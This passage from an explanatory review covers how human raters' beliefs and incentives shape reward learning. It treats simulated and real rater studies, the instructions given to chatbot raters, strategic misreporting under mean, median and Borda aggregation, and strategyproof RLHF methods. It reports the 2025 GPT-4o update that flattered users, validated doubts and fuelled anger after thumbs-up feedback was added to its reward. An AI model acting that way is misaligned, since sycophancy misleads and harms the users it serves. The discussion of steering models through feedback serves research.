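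The pessimist might choose the inland road because they think the cliff clip is about to end badly, which is an honest judgement of the clip. Or they might choose it strategically, because they worry that choosing the cliff road will teach the car to use it. The researchers told participants that their choices would help improve the car, partly to make them think about how a learning car might behave, so either reason could have influenced the answers. Telling some raters that the car has finished learning would help separate the two reasons.

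Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should ideally judge clips by what the car will be able to do after training, not by what a perfect driver could do. They tested this with simulated raters and a learner that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. When half of the learner's moves were random, feedback from raters who knew this led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for raters who assumed it made no mistakes. When the learner made no random moves, feedback from raters who knew this led to an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for raters who thought half of its moves were random.

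But accurate beliefs were not always best. When 10% of the learner's moves were random, raters who assumed the learner was perfect produced better results than those who knew the truth (3.1 compared with 1.5). Real raters would also struggle to form accurate beliefs, because they would have to predict how well training would go.

### Raters who misunderstand the world

In August 2026, Shaheen and colleagues published their study of slippery ground, mentioned earlier, in the proceedings of IJCAI, a major AI conference. They studied a belief about the environment, not the algorithm.

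The participants, mostly undergraduates, helped plan routes for an elf who wanted a cookie on the far side of a field of holes. The researchers randomly showed them either dry grass or ice, then told a random half that the ground was stable and the other half that it was extremely slippery. Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route close to the holes.

Next, they gave feedback in three games, in random order. In one they chose between two routes, in another they corrected a route by dragging points on it, and in the third they placed obstacles to stop the elf and make it choose a new route. They never saw the elf walk any of these routes, so they couldn't find out whether it would slip.

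The results below are in standard deviations. A positive number means that people who read the warning saw more danger, or gave feedback that favoured routes better suited to slippery ground. Each total is the sum of the two effects that Shaheen and colleagues report separately.

| Effect of the warning | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| On the perceived risk of slipping | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| On feedback, through perceived risk | 0.59 | 0.33 |
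| On feedback, in other ways | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| On feedback, in total | 1.07 | 0.99 |

The warning had a large effect on feedback, and the researchers found no evidence that the effect differed among the three games. A designer can't expect to avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

It's less certain how much of the change came from what people believed about the ground. Perceived risk accounts for a little over half of the effect on grass and a third of the effect on ice. The rest may come from beliefs that a single rating didn't capture, or from people doing what they thought the warning was meant to make them do. The estimates for perceived risk also rest partly on a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the warnings but not the beliefs. Perhaps cautious people both rate routes as riskier and choose longer ones.

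The study did not train a learner on the feedback, so the feedback's effect on the learned reward is inferred, not measured. A simple example shows how the effect would arise. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and falling into a hole a penalty of 100, and a rater thinks the elf has a one in three chance of slipping in from a tile beside a hole. Crossing one such tile has an expected penalty of about 33, so the rater chooses a detour of 4 extra steps.

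If the ground is stable and the designer assumes the rater knows this, the designer will conclude from the detour that the rater dislikes the tile itself by more than 4, or prefers longer routes. An elf trained on this reward will keep taking detours around holes it could never fall into. Shaheen and colleagues cite research by Gong and Zhang in which ignoring people's mistaken beliefs could even lead a learner to infer the opposite of what they wanted.

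A rater who thinks the elf is clumsy would choose the same detour as one who thinks the ground is slippery, so the choice alone can't show which belief led to it. The difference matters because training may make the elf less clumsy but won't change the ground.

### Clips that leave less to guess

Designers can reduce the influence of raters' forecasts by pairing clips that end in the same position, because the rater's estimate of what follows is then the same for both and cancels out. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulations, these pairs sped up learning, especially when forecasts strongly influenced the raters' choices. But a designer who uses only these pairs can't ask raters whether it is better to end up on the cliff road or the inland road.

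Another option is to show complete attempts. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this, and notes that the sum-of-rewards and regret formulas are equivalent when both attempts start and end in the same state and no randomness is involved. But a single choice between two long attempts gives the learner little information about which steps made one better.

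### Teaching raters to follow the formula

Designers could also change how raters choose, without changing the formula or the clips. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game. In each experiment, they tried to move one group towards choosing by the sum of rewards and another towards choosing by regret, and compared both with a control group.

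The simplest way to influence people's choices was to show them numbers. One group saw each clip's score, another saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and the control group saw neither. About 40 people in each group provided usable data. Choices moved towards whichever formula the numbers came from (p < 0.01 for both). But a designer can display these numbers only if they already know the reward they are trying to learn, so this tested only whether people could be influenced at all.

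The researchers then trained people to work out the numbers for themselves. Ten people learned to calculate a clip's "score so far" and ten its "biggest possible final score", which amounts to regret when both clips start in the same place. Both groups practised choosing by their rule, with feedback. Each group's later choices fitted its rule much better than the control group's did (p < 0.01 for both).

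When the researchers taught the rules in the delivery game and then tested new groups in a space game with different rewards, only the sum-of-rewards training had a detectable effect on choices. People trained on regret found it harder to concentrate, and the researchers suspect they were tired. The control group's choices were already close to the regret formula, which left less room for improvement.

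The last method changed only the question. The researchers asked the control group, "Which path do you prefer?" They asked a second group which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage them to add up rewards, and a third group which path reflected "better decision-making", to encourage them to think about regret. The question about outcomes had a small effect (p < 0.05), and the question about decision-making had no significant effect.

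Wording can also have unintended effects. One version of the game had tunnels that sent the van to random places. In that version, a question meant to make people consider where the van ended up instead shifted their choices towards judging its decisions.

The experiments on training and wording had only nine or ten people in each group. Their statistical tests treat up to 500 choices per group as independent observations, although each person made about 50 of them, so the p-values overstate the evidence. The researchers also had to replace many participants who had misunderstood the game or not paid attention. In the first training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

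More predictable choices didn't always lead to a better learned reward either. Training people to choose by the sum of rewards in the delivery game made their choices fit the formula, but a learner trained on those choices did comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the weakness Knox and colleagues had found in the formula.

A more basic objection is that people who learn to fit a formula may stop expressing what they think. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't try to change what people want, only how they turn it into a choice. This distinction is clear in the delivery game, because the researchers set the value of every coin and sheep in advance, but it is less clear outside a game. If people often make up their preferences on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, teaching them how to choose could help create the preferences it is supposed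 to reveal.

Even in the game, the group trained on the sum of rewards learned not to choose a van just because it looked likely to score more later. Someone who followed this rule would have to prefer the car that is about to hit the wall. They would also have to call clips A and B equally good, although one robot is nearly at the goal and the other is walking away from it.

The participants noticed the problem. When the researchers asked how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the average was 4.2 for the sum of rewards and 6.3 for regret. Answers from people trained on the sum of rewards may still be useful to a learner that uses the same formula, but they will mislead anyone who later reads them as ordinary opinions. The designer should therefore at least record which rule the raters followed.

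Correcting a rater's beliefs interferes less with their judgement than telling them how to choose. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limitations and regularly showing them how it currently behaves. They recommend showing a representative sample, since a company that showed only the successes could push raters towards the answers it wanted.

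## Rating language models: what raters are told, and what happens if some steer

People paid to rate chatbot answers get detailed instructions on what makes an answer good. They are usually told much less about how their ratings will affect the chatbot, and some never learn which company they are working for.

### What the instructions cover

OpenAI published some of its instructions to raters in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The raters were contractors who judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. In borderline cases, they had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

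These excerpts come from the instructions for OpenAI's final tests, in which truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. When contractors rated answers for training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first. A useful but slightly harmful answer could therefore win during training and lose in the tests, even if the rater's own opinion of it stayed the same.

A dataset from Anthropic gives an idea of how much such instructions matter. Raters judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained a separate reward model on each half and tested both on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer above a safe one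 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness ratings. The two halves also contain different conversations, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

More recent guides also focus on the answer. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents from a project in which hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. The contractors read a user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. According to one guide, the style should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human, so these raters know something about how OpenAI wants the model to change.

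Academic researchers often ask raters only which answer they personally prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive. The researchers took care not to suggest that a more personalised answer was better.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely make clear what role they want raters to play. Raters may stand in for the designers, supply evidence about some fact or about public opinion, or decide on the public's behalf. The wording of a question can push them towards one of these roles. "Which best fits company policy?" asks for the designers' view. "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" gives raters a say in what the system does.

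Asking raters what the system should produce also changes what counts as honest feedback, because the question is directly about the value of the learner's later behaviour, V(b(f)) in the earlier notation. A rater who considers how their feedback will affect the chatbot is doing what the designer asked. If the designer had asked only which answer the rater liked, the same reasoning could make the feedback misleading. Coyne's argument is conceptual, and whether raters notice these differences in wording remains to be tested.

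### Raters who do not know the client

Other raters know much less than the ChatGPT contractors. In 2023 the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed people who label data for AI companies, and many did not know what they were working on or whose technology they were helping to develop (NPR Illinois, 2023). Dzieza said this was because the work reveals how companies train their AI, which they want to keep secret.

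Secrecy has continued as the work has become more specialised. Longreads describes a later Verge feature by Dzieza, based on interviews with dozens of workers, about companies that pay professionals to produce data for automating their own jobs. One worker, whose managers referred only to "the client", wrote model answers and grading criteria without knowing whose AI they would train or what the project was for.

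Workers who don't know who the client is still have beliefs about what their work is for. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. About 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

Someone who expects the AI to take their job has a motive to train it badly, though the survey contains no evidence that anyone did. Poor ratings could also have simpler causes. About 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been trained enough to do, and more than half of those with a target time per task felt it was often too short. The survey's organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied workers may be over-represented.

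The survey covered what workers think the AI is for, but not how they think it learns from them. As of late 2026, no one appears to have measured what paid raters of language models believe about the training algorithm. This is the main gap in the evidence on these raters, because the studies with bargaining games, music players and simulated dogs give only indirect evidence of what they might do.

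In a simple first study, researchers could ask raters whether they expect a chatbot to copy the answer they choose, learn a general lesson from it or ignore it, and how much they think one rating counts. They could then explain the algorithm to a random half and see whether that group's ratings change. They would need many raters, because people are inconsistent even when they aren't trying to steer the model. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs of answers again three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time.

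### How a thumbs-up became a reward

ChatGPT's users can also rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

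OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 3 points lower on the thumbs signal. If thumbs carry a fifth of the main signal's weight, the frank answer leads by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If they carry half its weight, the flattering answer leads by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so training favours flattery even though users' clicks haven't changed.

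A thumbs-up might mean "thank you", "I agree", "this solved my problem" or "give me more of this". OpenAI's account doesn't establish which of these users meant, or whether they knew that a click could train the model, so the episode is not evidence of strategic feedback. Users could have produced the same result by clicking on whatever pleased them, without thinking about the algorithm. Like the dog that paced for praise, the model learned to do what got a positive reaction.

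Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and counted, among other things, how often they gave it a thumbs-up. This check had a related weakness, because a model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on such a test. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive, a decision it later called wrong.

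It isn't clear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and described its explanation as an early assessment. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

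### Exaggerating to move an average

Some people know that a system is learning from them and want to steer it, like the Twitter users who taught Tay to post racist messages. How far they can steer it depends on how the designer combines their feedback with everyone else's.

Suppose three raters report how warm a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 3, 5 and 7. The designer can use either the mean of their reports or the median, which is the middle one.

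| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 and 7 (all honest) | 5 | 5 |
| 3, 5 and 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 0, 5 and 10 | 5 | 5 |

With the mean, the rater who wants 7 can report 10 and get 6 instead of 5. If the rater who wants 3 responds by reporting 0, the mean goes back to 5. The chatbot is then as warm as it would have been with honest reports, but the designer will think people disagree much more than they do.

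If the ratings are combined by taking the median, the rater who wants 7 gains nothing by reporting 10. They could change the result only by reporting less than 5, which would make the chatbot colder.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters report. The median is strategyproof here as long as everyone prefers a result closer to their own ideal. Its drawback is that it doesn't reflect how far the other raters are from the middle. If two of the three raters want 5, the result is 5 whether the third wants 6 or 10.

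### How pooled comparisons count votes

Raters of language models usually compare answers instead of giving a number, so they can't just report 10. But Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters can still have a reason to lie. They prove that when a designer pools many raters' comparisons and fits the standard formula, the reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a points-based voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to fit it, and raters who compare every pair of answers equally often.

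In a Borda election with three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and none to the last. In comparison data, an answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers.

Suppose five raters compare answers A, B and C. Three of them like A best, then B, then C. The other two like B best, then A, then C. These two can help B by pretending that A is worse than C.

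| | A's average share of wins | B's average share of wins | C's average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Two raters put A last | 60% | 70% | 20% |

The lie puts B ahead, although three of the five raters still choose A over both B and C. If a designer fits the standard formula to these choices, B's reward comes out about 0.3 higher than A's. The reward model then predicts that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, although 60% of the raters chose A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this is a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head to head.

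The two raters needed to know that A was B's main rival and to have a chance to compare A with C. This would be hard to arrange for someone who sees a few unrelated prompts, but might be easier for a group that wanted to promote a political slant across many prompts.

Pooling ratings can also go wrong when every rater is honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that asks students whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose this information is worth 10 to the 20% who need it and −1 to the other 80%, who find it a slight nuisance. Its average value is 1.2, but students prefer the answer without it in four comparisons out of five, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

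Comparisons can't show how much the grant matters to the students who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the correct ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings could show how much the grant matters, but they would also allow the kind of exaggeration that moved the mean from 5 to 6.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" defines "hidden context" as anything that affects feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. Its examples include a rater's income and the instructions the rater followed. A rater's mental model of the learner also fits the definition.

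Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign to the designer that something unrecorded is affecting the ratings. When they applied one version of this method, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% for the harmlessness ratings alone, and 53% for the two sets combined. The drop in the combined figure revealed the conflicting instructions, even though the method had no record of which ones each rater had followed.

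The designer can then favour answers that score well even near the bottom of their range. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Using this approach with another version of the method reduced that to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. But the method can't show why raters disagree, so it can't distinguish raters who put A last to help B from raters who disliked A.

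### What it costs to remove the incentive to lie

A designer might prefer a method that gives raters no reason to lie. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method produces a result at least k times worse than the best possible one, where k is the number of raters. They judge results by their average value to the raters.

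The proof relies on Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem about voting from the 1970s. If voters can have any preferences, a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options, and either kind of rule can produce very bad results.

Suppose there are ten raters and the method always follows the tenth. Nine raters value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0, while the tenth values X at 0.99 and Y at 1. The method picks Y, which is worth 0.1 on average, although X is worth almost 1 on average and only 0.01 less than Y to the tenth rater.

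This is a worst case, and ordinary disagreements may do much less harm. The theorem also doesn't apply to the three raters on the warmth scale, because each prefers a result closer to their own ideal. Buening and colleagues look for similar conditions under which a median can work for language models.

Their method has three steps:

1. From each rater's own comparisons, estimate how much weight that rater gives to each feature of an answer, such as warmth or brevity, and how uncertain the estimate is.
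2. For each feature, take the median weight across the raters, allowing for the uncertainty.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of the medians that fit the data.

If the estimates were perfect, this would amount to a majority vote on each feature. The chatbot would become warmer if more than half of the raters wanted more warmth, however strongly they claimed to want it.

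The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can leave a small gain from lying. The upper limit on that gain halves when raters provide four times as many comparisons. This holds only if each rater's comparisons cover the full range of what the chatbot might do, so collecting thousands of comparisons about recipes alone would not help.

Two further assumptions are harder to meet with a real chatbot. One is that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, but developers generally represent rewards with a neural network. The other is that the chatbot can adjust each feature independently. If warmer answers are always longer, a rater who wants short answers could gain by pretending to dislike warmth, even with a majority vote on each feature.

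Buening and colleagues also prove that the method approaches the best possible result as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. Their proof relies on the median getting closer to the mean as more raters join, which need not happen when a minority cares far more than everyone else, as with the students who need the Pell Grant. Adding raters also makes errors in the individual estimates matter more. With four times as many raters, each must provide 16 times as many comparisons to keep the limit on that part of the error the same.

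### Raters who do not calculate

The raters in this theory know exactly what they want, understand how the method combines their answers, and choose the most effective lie. Real trainers often don't calculate like this. For example, people training an AI to respond to their own offers kept rejecting low offers at their own expense.

Paid raters also have little to gain from steering. If 1,000 people reported how warm a chatbot should be, someone who said 10 instead of 7 would raise the mean by 0.003. If the employer noticed that their ratings were unusual, that person could lose the work, which paid a median of $15 an hour in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity.

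Some employers check for unusual ratings. For InstructGPT, OpenAI selected contractors partly by how well their rankings agreed with those of its researchers. In an early project, however, Anthropic chose the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025).

A rater whose job depends on agreement has more reason to work out which ratings the company wants than to steer the chatbot. A designer should want this if the raters are, in Coyne's terms, standing in for the designers. But if the designer wants to learn what the public thinks, the ratings will mostly reflect the company's own opinions.

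Raters who don't work out which report serves them best can also cause trouble for a strategyproof method, because it removes the benefit of lying but can't stop people from lying. Suppose the rater who wants a warmth of 5 wrongly believes that the system uses the mean, expects the others to report very low numbers, and reports 10 to compensate. If the others honestly report 3 and 7, the median is 7, whereas an honest report would have made it the 5 the rater wanted.

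A designer who uses such a method would have to persuade raters that honesty serves them best. The experiments on consent notices suggest that publishing an explanation won't be enough, since most people chose not to read the notices. The designer could instead let raters practise with a small example like the one above, and check that they understand it before their ratings count.
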